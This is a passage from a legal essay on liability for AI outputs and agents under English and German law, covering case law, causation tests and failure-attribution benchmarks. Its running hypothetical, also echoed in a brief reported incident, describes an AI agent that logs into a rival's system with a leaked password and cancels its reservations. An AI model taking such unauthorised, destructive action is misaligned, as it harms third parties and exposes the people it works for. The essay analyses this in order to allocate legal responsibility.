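OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because the lyrics could not have appeared without their prompts. The court replied: "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025). According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple, that OpenAI had selected the training data and was responsible for the models' architecture, and that the models generated the specific content. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* describes a prompt, on the court's view, as merely triggering what the model does. The ruling was a first-instance judgment and not yet final, and Meese thought an appeal very likely.

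The same court looked more closely at prompts in a case against Suno, whose software generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics of six songs, with the title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt unchanged, four times for one song and 176 times for another. On 31 July 2026 the court held Suno liable for the resulting tracks (LG München I, 2026). In a passage on American law, which it considered because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the court attributed the tracks to Suno because the prompts were "simple" and left the result open. Repeating the prompts made no difference, because GEMA had not revised them to steer the music towards the originals. The reasoning implies that a user who steers the system towards an infringing result might be responsible for it.

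The nearest English decision is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court decided in November 2025. Getty, a stock-photograph agency, complained that Stability's image generator sometimes produced pictures with imitations of the Getty and iStock watermarks. Stability argued that its users' prompts had produced the watermarks and that it had not itself used the trade marks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the watermarks came from the training images and Stability, as the model's provider, controlled the training data. She found infringement in only a few examples from early versions of the model. For later versions she had no evidence that real users in the UK had encountered a watermark, and she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

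The judge also had a reason in trade mark law to look to the provider. Infringement requires use in the course of trade, as the UK Government notes, so a private user who generated a watermarked picture would seldom infringe, and without the provider there might be nobody to sue. The appeal that the government reported in March 2026 concerned a different finding, that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

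The government says that the user, the provider of the system and anyone who later deals with an output that infringes copyright "may all be liable", depending on the circumstances. The same report treats the prompter as the usual author of an output, but it does not limit liability to the prompter. A common view among respondents to the government's consultation was that developers and users should both be liable for infringing outputs, but preferably developers, although many of these answers followed a campaign's template.

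All this counts against the idea that whoever owns an output is also liable for it. If the government is right about authorship, a person who types a simple request into ChatGPT owns whatever section 9(3) protects in the answer, while OpenAI may have to pay if the answer reproduces someone's lyrics. The Munich court held both OpenAI and Suno liable, even though OpenAI does not claim copyright in its models' outputs and Suno gives paying subscribers rights to exploit their tracks commercially.

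Someone could restore the link by reading section 9(3) as Kitchin did. He credited Jones because Jones's rules determined the frames, and the Munich court held OpenAI responsible because its models determined the text, so on that reading the developer receives both the benefit and the burden. But OpenAI would then be the author of vast numbers of other people's letters and essays, which it does not want and the government does not accept. It is more plausible to define "benefit" as revenue, since OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT whoever owns the text. Revenue may well be a good reason to make providers pay, but it is not part of the arrangements test.

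These rulings are a limited guide to agents. In each, the output reproduced something from training data that the provider had chosen. The hygiene claim was not in anybody's training data. The agent composed it to further the owner's goal, using whatever it had gathered over several days. OpenAI was also both developer and operator, and CMS, another law firm, describes it as responsible "as developer and provider of the models", so the judgment doesn't help us choose between Norr and Harbour. The point about open-ended prompts is the most likely to apply to agents. The less the user specifies, the stronger the case for holding the companies behind the system responsible, and an instruction to fill some empty rooms specifies very little.

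### One principle for copyright, patents and harm

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, make the most direct attempt to treat ownership and liability together. They use "fluid agency" for behaviour that is partly random, responds to earlier exchanges and adapts to the user. In their main example, a research agent works for a scholar who has often asked about comparative constitutional law, and the agent begins to add foreign cases without being told to. The idea might be the agent's own or might come from the scholar's preferences, and what the agent found will in turn influence the scholar's next request. Mukherjee and Chang call the result "unmappability", the practical impossibility of reliably assigning parts of an output to the human or the machine. They argue that activity logs do not solve the problem, because a log records inputs and outputs but not where an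 idea came from.

Their solution is "functional equivalence". Where reasonable record-keeping fails to separate human and machine contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent and allocate rights and responsibility on other grounds. Copyright law would presume that the human who orchestrated the work, or the organisation that commissioned it, is entitled to authorship. The claimant would have to identify that human, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a person had reviewed and approved the final version. In patent law, the inventors would be the people who orchestrated the discovery, checked it and put it into practice, even if the AI system had supplied the crucial insight.

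Mukherjee and Chang want liability for harm to depend on who controlled the system's design and deployment, rather than on "intractable causal inquiries". In high-risk areas, developers might be strictly liable, and the organisations that deploy AI would face wider liability. Companies that tested and monitored their systems properly could face less liability. For common but less serious harms, they suggest compensation funds modelled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Users would remain liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse.

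The paper therefore gives the benefits to the orchestrator and most of the burdens to developers and deployers, although it sets out to apply one principle everywhere. The orchestrator can also be the deployer, as when a company commissions work from an agent it has deployed itself, but in the guesthouse example they would be different parties. This division is sensible, and it is further evidence against the third premise of the argument from ownership to blame. But Mukherjee and Chang reject a rival proposal, a new kind of right in AI outputs, partly because it "breaks the essential link between rights and responsibility", and their own scheme breaks that link too.

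They also describe the UK rule, section 9(3), inconsistently. They first list it among the approaches that fail because they depend on separating human from machine contributions. In a later footnote, they say their presumption resembles section 9(3), which they now count among the outcome-focused rules that work. The second description is more accurate, because once a work has no human author, a court applying section 9(3) looks for an arranger and doesn't need to divide up the text. Their presumption applies only after someone has tried and failed to separate the contributions, so it has the weakness they attribute to the UK rule.

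The brochure shows a more practical problem with the proposal. Clear evidence of "purely autonomous generation" without meaningful human orchestration would defeat the presumption, and the guesthouse logs are close to being such evidence. The owner also could not truthfully certify that she had reviewed the brochure, because she had never seen it. The proposal works for the scholar who goes back and forth with a research agent all afternoon, but it helps much less when someone gives an agent one instruction and comes back four days later, which is where the ownership question is hardest.

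Even when contributions are entangled, the causes of a harm may be traceable. It may be impossible to say whether an idea in a report was the scholar's or the machine's, but still possible to work out why a machine hurt someone. Mukherjee and Chang's main illustration is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, where they describe an "inextricable blend" of design limitations and the safety driver's negligence. But American accident investigators did separate the contributing factors. They found that the driver had failed to watch the road, that Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate, and that the system had not correctly classified the pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver bore the criminal responsibility. That outcome may be unjust, as Mukherjee and Chang think, but this wouldn't make the causes unknowable. Likewise,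 it may be clear from the guesthouse logs which step led to the cancelled reservations, even if it isn't clear whose idea the brochure was.

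## Factual causation: who and what made the difference

Suppose the guesthouse logs show that step 612 started the sub-agent that cancelled the rival's reservations. The rival then knows which software did the damage, but it can sue only people and companies. To win a negligence claim, it must prove factual causation by showing that the carelessness of one of them made a difference.

### The but-for test

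English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's careless conduct. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), a hospital doctor sent a night watchman home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor was careless, but the watchman would have died even with proper treatment, so the hospital was not liable.

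Nobody would have cancelled the reservations if the guesthouse owner had never used an agent, if Harbour had never sold the agent, or if Norr had never trained the model. By this test, all three are causes, and so is the rival's own decision to take bookings online. The test rules out people who made no difference but gives no way to choose among the rest.

These comparisons remove each party entirely, whereas negligence law replaces only the careless conduct and keeps everything else the same. The rival therefore has to say what each defendant should have done. Perhaps the owner should have told the agent to use only her own accounts. Harbour could have blocked logins to systems the user does not control, and Norr could have trained the model more thoroughly to refuse unauthorised access. Harbour's block would very probably have prevented the break-in. The owner's narrower instruction would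 have prevented it only if the agent had obeyed, and Norr's extra training would have made it less likely, though by an unknown amount.

The same problem arises if we imagine that a party was never involved. Without Norr, Harbour would probably have licensed another developer's model, which might have done the same thing.

An agent can also behave differently each time it runs the same task, so there may be no single answer to what it would have done. Mills & Reeve report that the UKJT expects experts to help by experimenting with prompts and scenarios. Suppose an expert runs the guesthouse task 1,000 times with the original instruction, and the agent breaks into the rival's system in 40 runs. In another 1,000 runs with the narrower instruction, it does so in 4. If the narrower wording never leads to a break-in that would not have happened under the original, the original wording accounts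 for 36 of the 40 break-ins, or 90%. A civil claimant only has to show a probability above 50% that the wording made the difference, so the rival would succeed on this point.

If the narrower instruction still produces 30 break-ins, the original wording accounts for only 10 of the 40, or 25%, and the claim against the owner fails even though her wording raised the risk by a third. English judges have treated this kind of arithmetic cautiously in disease cases, because it describes a group of cases rather than the one before the court. The experiment may also be imperfect, since by the time of a trial Norr may have retired the model and the rival may have rebuilt its website.

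Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT considers the but-for test flexible enough for AI in general, but accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) records that the UKJT describes such difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. That seems right, and AI cases may be easier in one respect, because an expert can often run an agent again to test what would otherwise have happened. No such test could show whether treatment would have saved the watchman.

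### When several causes would each have been enough

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a harm has more causes than were necessary to produce it. Imagine a second guesthouse whose owner uses another careless company's agent. Both agents enter the rival's system, and each sends a command to delete every August reservation. The system processes the two commands at the same time. Each company can truthfully say that the rival would have lost the reservations anyway, so neither is a but-for cause.

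The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed an alternative, which Richard Wright later refined and named the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. One such set is the first agent's command, a working booking system and the lack of a backup. Together these were enough to destroy the reservations, but without the command the other two would not have been. The first command is therefore a cause, and so is the second, because it is a necessary part of a matching set. The weather that night is not a cause, because the set is enough without it.

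With AI agents, it is hard to say which conditions are "enough" to produce an outcome. An instruction to fill some rooms isn't enough to produce a break-in if only 40 of 1,000 runs lead to one. To complete the set, we have to add the random choices the model made in the run that led to the break-in. The instruction then counts as a cause, but so does almost everything else that shaped the run. NESS deals with surplus causes, but it includes as many minor contributors as the but-for test does.

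English courts have not adopted NESS as their general test, but the Supreme Court has accepted the intuition behind it. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about business losses during the pandemic, the judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when only 13 or 14 were needed. No individual's effort was necessary or sufficient, yet the judges thought it appropriate to call each person's involvement a cause.

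### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give only a yes or a no. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure. Take a factor that contributed to an outcome, and let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. The factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

A factor that was already decisive has k = 0 and a degree of 1. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

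Their standard example is a vote between two candidates. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter made the difference. Five of the others would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one remaining supporter's vote decided the election. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every member of the majority is already decisive and has a degree of 1. In the bus example, if 13 people would have been enough, seven of the twenty would have to stop pushing before any remaining person became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/8.

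Now suppose that in Harbour's product, a planning agent proposes each risky action and three reviewing agents vote on it. The action goes ahead if at least two approve. The planner proposes the break-in and all three reviewers approve it. Without the proposal there would have been nothing to approve, so the planner has a degree of 1. A reviewer's vote would have been decisive only if one of the other two had refused, so each reviewer has a degree of 1/2. If only two had approved, each of those two would have a degree of 1 and the reviewer that refused would have a degree of 0.

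The four degrees in the unanimous case add up to 2.5, so they are not shares of a loss. They also depend on what we count as a separate factor. All three reviewers may run on Norr's model, and a single change in its training could have made them all refuse. In that case, Norr's training has a degree of 1, although each vote it shaped has only 1/2. The owner's instruction and Harbour's decision to allow sub-agents also have a degree of 1, because the break-in depended on each. The degrees differ among the agents but not among the people the rival could sue.

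It would also be easy to manipulate. If Harbour used 21 reviewers with a majority of 11, a unanimous vote would give each a degree of only 1/11, although 21 copies of the same model are hardly a better safeguard than three. A court that finds several parties liable does have to divide the loss between them, and judges consider both how blameworthy each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed. Chockler and Halpern's measure might help them assess contribution when the contributions are independent, but copies of one model rarely act independently.

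### What the UKJT adds to the but-for test

The UKJT identifies two established exceptions that a court might extend to AI. The first is material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one party's contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant then has to show only that a party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage. Courts have used the principle mainly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. The UKJT sees "no reason in principle" not to apply it to AI, relying on the Supreme Court's recent endorsement of it as a more general principle.

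*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The example is awkward because either both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, which makes each plant an ordinary but-for cause, or each was sufficient alone. With three plants, any two of which would have crossed the threshold, no single discharge is necessary or sufficient. Agents could easily produce the same pattern, for example if three guesthouses' agents flooded a rival's website with requests and any two would have crashed it.

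The exception is less useful for the original break-in, because the owner, Harbour and Norr each supplied a different thing necessary for it, rather than similar contributions that added up. The but-for test already covers all three, and the dispute would be about what would have changed if each of them had acted carefully.

The second exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the barrister Anirudh Mandagere explains that the UKJT suggests a court might also relax the usual test where an AI system is so opaque that scientists cannot determine what would otherwise have happened.

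Judges would probably be slow to extend *Fairchild* in this way. They have kept it within narrow limits, and it depends on proof being impossible, which is harder to show when an expert can rerun the agent. Even if they did extend it, the rival might not recover in full. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each *Fairchild* defendant's liability to its share of the risk, and Parliament reversed that result only for mesothelioma, the cancer in those cases.

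Sometimes the cause is unclear only because nobody kept a record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim over hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that where a defendant's breach has made proof difficult, a court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the UKJT would apply this rule to a company that should have recorded an AI system's inputs and did not. *Keefe* looks like the more useful case for victims of agents, since missing logs are common and applying the rule requires no new law. But the rival would still have to show that Harbour should have kept the missing records.

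### What the logs can prove

Research on debugging gives some idea of what Harbour should record. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and asked AI models to find the agent and step at fault. With full logs, their standard method found the right agent in 66% of runs and the exact step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method re-run the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33%. A deployer that keeps only its agents' outputs is therefore discarding evidence that helps to locate the fault.

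The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs. The best method at the time found the right agent about half the time and the exact step about one time in seven. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models on Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,140 much longer failed runs, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank a run's steps by how likely each is to be the source of the error. The table gives the best score in each column, and these scores did not always come from the same model.

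| Failed runs | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | 9 | 67% | 52% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, longer runs | 29 | 82% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 51% | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6 | 85% | 89% | Duan and colleagues |

The high scores in the last row come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the error's location is known. On two sets of natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program found the exact step in only 27% and 37% of runs. Even with planted errors, its accuracy fell to 49% on agent frameworks it had not seen in training, about the same as always choosing the last step. An expert witness would usually face a natural failure in an unfamiliar system.

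Long runs most closely resemble the guesthouse case. In half of those that Zhang and colleagues studied, at least 48 steps followed the original error. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the room prices. The researchers' method traces each suspicious step to the instruction behind it, to determine whether an agent introduced an error or received it from another agent. It reached 24% with one model, and up to 31.5% with stronger models on a sample of 200 runs. The 51% for finding the right agent is less impressive given that always naming the role most often responsible for each type of task would score 40%.

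People also find it hard to identify the step at fault. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' annotators who independently examined the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their answers were more than 20 steps apart. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the step at fault in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that many failures have several defensible explanations. One analyst may blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another thinks that was a reasonable way to start. On this view, scores are low partly because benchmarks accept only one answer.

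The benchmarks also define fault differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to notice. Zhang and colleagues blame the invention, because it is the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues blame the checker if its job was to catch such mistakes. Both steps pass the but-for test, so the disagreement is about what each agent was supposed to do, and better logs would not settle it.

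The broader question of whether the agent or its task was at fault is easier to answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge that could run code classified the sources of failures on a software benchmark almost as consistently as people did, with an agreement score of 0.833, against 0.929 between human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker judges tended to attribute failures to a faulty task when the agent was at fault. In a lawsuit, that error would favour the companies behind the agent over the person who wrote the instruction.

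The rival may not need to identify the exact step that went wrong. If Harbour supplied every agent in the run, it makes little difference to Harbour's liability whether the planner or the sub-agent went wrong first. The step matters more when different companies supplied the agents, or when the parties disagree about which safeguard would have worked. These studies also examine failed tasks, whereas the booking agent may have succeeded in filling the rooms. The command that cancelled the reservations should be easy to find in a complete log. It is harder to work out what led to that command, which might be the owner's wording, the model's training or an instruction a stranger planted on a web page.

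### Finding who launched the agent

This assumes that the rival knows whose agent it was. At first it may have only a list of cancellations and the internet address of a rented server. An English court can order a company that has become mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to disclose who committed it. The rival could use such orders to make the server company identify Harbour, and then to make Harbour identify the owner from its account records. Each step depends on the company having kept records, and some of the companies may be abroad.

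An agent is harder to trace to a person if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs the agent on their own computer, because there may be no deployer with customer records. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the victim of a hit-and-run could not sue an unidentified driver for damages, since there was no way to notify the driver of the claim. Someone harmed by an agent would face the same obstacle if the person who launched it were unknown.

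Sub-agents add more links to trace. An investigator needs to know which agent started each sub-agent and with what instructions, including when a sub-agent passes work to another company's agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers that could link to information about the system and the people involved. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed digital credentials that record which user delegated a task to which agent, and with what limits.

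Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to at least one identified person or company. While an agent worked, software would check its actions against its legal authority, which could be revoked. They also want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems.

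Registration would help most with agents that behave openly, such as one that makes a booking and later disputes the bill. It would help less with the break-in, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password looks like a member of staff and has no reason to present its identifier. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. The rival could learn from a register whom to sue, but it would still have to prove that this person's carelessness made a difference.

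Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that investigators can always trace an agent's decision to a person, because there may be no causal link they could follow. He prefers a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever accepts an input is responsible for what they do with it. For example, the model need not answer a prompt, and the agent need not act on the model's answer. Burgess places ultimate responsibility for an agent on its owner, which would spare the rival much of the investigation. But the Downstream Principle alone does not establish that the owner is ultimately responsible. Burgess also holds the agent's tools responsible for allowing it access, and in the guesthouse case the system furthest downstream, which accepted the cancellations, belonged to the victim.

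## Intervening acts: when an agent's own decision breaks the chain

The guesthouse owner, Harbour and Norr all contributed to the break-in, but so did many people whom nobody would sue, including the engineers who built the internet. Courts therefore don't hold everyone who contributed to a harm responsible for it. They may rule out a defendant because someone or something else intervened after the defendant's conduct. If an AI agent's own decision could count as an intervening act, the owner, Harbour and Norr could each point to step 612, where the agent chose to start the sub-agent, and argue that their responsibility ended there.

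### The firework in the market

The classic English case on intervening acts is *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. A man called Willis picked it up and threw it across the market to protect himself and the gingerbread. It landed on the stall of another man, Ryal, who threw it on to save his own goods. It then hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes.

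Two other people threw the squib after Shepherd did, but the court still held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey did not regard Willis and Ryal as "free agents", because they had acted under a pressing need to protect themselves. Sir William Blackstone dissented, mainly because he thought Scott had brought the wrong kind of claim. He also thought Willis could have brushed the squib to the ground or thrown it out of the open side of the building. The judges disagreed about how much choice the men had, and the same disagreement arises over software that chooses its own next step.

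### A free, deliberate and informed act

Hart and Honoré turned De Grey's intuition into a principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A later person's act normally breaks the chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the two people were not working together. An act under threat is not free, a stumble is not deliberate, and someone who doesn't know a bottle contains poison is not informed.

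In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze spreads the fire, he has burned down the forest. If the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down, even though the forest would still be standing if the man had not dropped the cigarette. The principle protects people from being held responsible for whatever others choose to do with an opportunity. It also matches ordinary judgment, since psychologists have found that people favour free and deliberate human actions when they identify a cause.

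The House of Lords applied the principle in its strictest form in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). A man living in the same hostel as Kennedy wanted something to make him sleep. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a case note, Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction, holding that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when the user is a fully informed and responsible adult who freely injects the drug.

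Kennedy must have foreseen the injection, since he had filled the syringe for it, but this made no difference. If courts treated an agent's decision like the choice of an informed adult, it would not help a prosecutor to prove that Harbour expected its agent to break into other companies' systems. The Lords did make an exception for people whose choices are not fully their own, such as children and people acting under threats or deception.

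### When the intervening act was the risk

Judges in civil cases have been much more willing to trace a cause through somebody else's choice. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was injured stopping them. The van's owners blamed the boy and argued that the policeman had chosen to run into danger. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, because leaving the van was careless precisely because children might startle the horses and someone brave might try to stop them.

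Even a criminal's decision may not break the chain. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who was alone in a customer's house left the front door unlocked when he went to fetch wallpaper, and he had to pay for what a thief then stole. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator's duty included keeping thieves out. Lord Hoffmann later explained that the thief's act caused the loss when the question is whether the thief is responsible, and the decorator's carelessness caused it when the question is whether the decorator is. Whether the chain is broken therefore depends on whom the claimant is suing and what that person was supposed to prevent.

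*Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999) takes this further. The police knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself and carelessly left him the means to do so. The House of Lords held that his suicide did not break the chain, even assuming he was of sound mind, because it was exactly what the police had to guard against. The court halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death. If the rival guesthouse ignored two days of cancellation alerts, a court could reduce its damages in the same way. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view that this partial defence can apply to AI harms, for example where a user fails "to intervene when errors first emerged".

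None of this creates a general duty to control other people. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and gone to bed. Seven escaped on one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because the officers had control over the young men and damage to nearby boats was a likely result of letting them escape. Lord Reid thought that an intervening human act breaks the chain unless it was "very likely". Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to one owed to people with property near the island that the young men might steal or damage while getting away.

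Harbour arguably has more control over its agent than the officers had over the young men, since it can restrict the agent in advance and cut off its access at any moment. Lord Diplock's limit is harder to apply, because an online agent can reach a booking system in Auckland as easily as one across the road. A court might instead limit the duty to people the task puts at risk, such as the guesthouse's competitors.

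The House of Lords set a stricter limit on liability for other people's acts in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). Littlewoods bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline and left it empty. Young people broke in and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods was not liable, because an empty cinema is not an obvious fire hazard and the company did not know that intruders had lit fires there before. Lord Goff held that people generally have no duty to stop strangers from harming others. He allowed exceptions, including one for a person who carelessly creates a source of danger that others may foreseeably "spark off". His example was a man who stores the fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, where boys find them and burn down the house next door.

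Whether the booking agent is more like the cinema or the fireworks depends mainly on what Harbour enabled it to do. An agent that can only draft text for the owner to approve is closer to the cinema because it poses little danger to others, while one with a payment card, the ability to start sub-agents and no restriction on where it may log in is closer to the fireworks.

### Ordinary and extraordinary events

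The House of Lords took the broadest view of causation in a pollution case, *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. A wall around the tank would have held any spillage, but the company had attached a pipe that led to a drum outside the wall, and the tap had no lock. Someone, quite possibly a trespasser, opened the tap, and the tank emptied into the yard and then the river. The Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, an offence that does not require carelessness.

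Lord Hoffmann said that a vandal and the tank's owner can both have caused the pollution, so magistrates should not look for "the" cause. They should consider whether the vandal's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. An ordinary act leaves the owner responsible, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would happen to this owner or in this way. Vandalism is ordinary in this sense, while a terrorist attack on the tank would be extraordinary.

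A court can treat a sequence of events as ordinary even when its details are unusual. In the High Court's *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003), a tyre burst on a milk tanker on the M5 motorway. The debris knocked off a mudflap, the mudflap hit a safety rail, and the rail broke a pipe. About 4,000 litres of milk ran through a roadside drain into a brook. The company's technical director had never seen a burst tyre tear off that rail, but Lady Justice Hale held that the chain of causation was unbroken, since tyres do burst and everything else followed from driving that tanker on that road. The company won its appeal only on a separate defence for emergencies.

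Anyone defending Harbour would probably describe the break-in the way the technical director described the accident. The agent decided that the rival had too many guests, a search turned up a leaked password, the password still worked, and the sub-agent interpreted "free up demand" as an order to cancel. Each step may be rare, but on Lady Justice Hale's approach the question is whether the sequence came from the ordinary operation of the product, and such an agent ordinarily searches for unexpected routes to a goal. What counts as extraordinary also changes over time. A judge might have called an agent's break-in extraordinary in 2023, but would find that harder after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

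The *Empress Car* test applies to a strict liability pollution offence, and the Lords in *Kennedy* refused to extend its reasoning to supplying drugs. Lord Hoffmann himself said that common-sense answers about causation "will differ according to the purpose for which the question is asked". Horder (2024), in *Control over land and criminal pollution*, argues that the defendant's control better explains criminal responsibility in such cases. If that is right, the case for holding Harbour responsible is clearer than under the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary events, because the owner could neither see nor stop the sub-agent.

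### What an agent's decision resembles

The law could treat an agent's decision like a tool's malfunction, an animal's reaction, a child's act or an adult's choice, each of which has different legal consequences. Which comparison seems right depends partly on how the agent is described. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. By 2020 it thought this unnecessary, because what AI systems do is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying, or interfering with the systems". *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* points out that the technology had not become any less sophisticated between those dates.

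The failure of a tool rarely counts as an intervening act. If a mechanic fits brakes badly and they fail a week later, nobody treats the failure as a new event that relieves the mechanic of responsibility. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the UKJT's January 2026 draft takes a similar view of some AI. When courts decide whether a duty of care exists, they will often treat AI as a tool in the hands of whoever controls it. The comparison suits a booking agent that enters the wrong date. It suits the break-in less well, because the software didn't malfunction and found a way to do what the owner had asked.

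The bolting horses in *Haynes* are a closer comparison. A horse moves without anyone directing each step, but its owner cannot blame the horse for running. (Keepers of some animals are liable even without carelessness, under separate rules.) Unlike a frightened horse, however, the agent picked the rival as its target, worked out that guests whose bookings were cancelled would need other rooms, and chose a way to cancel those bookings.

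The UKJT develops a comparison with children, who do make plans. According to Mandagere, it reasons that a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. English judges have long taken this approach. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby did not need any and put the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave some to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison had reached the baby by a route she had not planned.

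In civil law, the child cases depend on supervision. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a boy of nearly four wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The council was liable because it could not explain how such a young child had got out. Two air gun cases show what counts as enough care. In *Bebee v Sales* (1916), a father let his 15-year-old son keep an air gun after the boy had broken a neighbour's window with it, and was liable when the boy injured another child's eye. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father had told his son never to use an air rifle outside the house and had good reason to think the boy would obey, so he was not liable when the boy disobeyed.

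On this comparison, an instruction to the booking agent to stay out of other people's systems would protect the owner or Harbour only if they had good reason to expect the agent to obey it. A company that had seen its agent ignore such instructions in testing would be in the position of the father in *Bebee*. This result is sensible and doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model.

The comparison with a small child is weaker as an explanation. A child's act leaves the chain intact because the child does not understand what it is doing, but a model that can write a competent essay on computer misuse law does not lack information in that way. If understanding were the test, models would become more like the adult in *Kennedy* as they improved, and their developers would be safer from liability. The comparison also leaves out that developers design their models and sell access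 to them.

The comparison with an adult fails instead because an agent has no legal personality. *Kennedy* concerned a "responsible" adult, and when such a person's choice breaks the chain, responsibility passes to that person. The dead man in *Kennedy* was responsible for the injection, and the thief in *Stansbie* could have gone to prison. Because no responsibility can pass to an agent, however well it plans, a court can decline to treat its decision as an adult's choice without deciding whether software can be free.

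The same reasoning applies when a person approves a step without understanding it. If the agent had asked the owner, "Resolve local booking conflicts?", and she had clicked "yes", her act would have been free and deliberate but not informed. Harbour could not rely on her click to break the chain, and might be more exposed because it designed the question.

### The UKJT's two conclusions

According to the final UKJT statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, a developer "and/or" deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy, and the supervision that people exercised or should have exercised. By contrast, when a bad actor misuses the system, the statement expects that the developer or deployer will probably not have to pay.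 It makes exceptions for AI whose danger was obvious and for a company that could and should have stopped the misuse.

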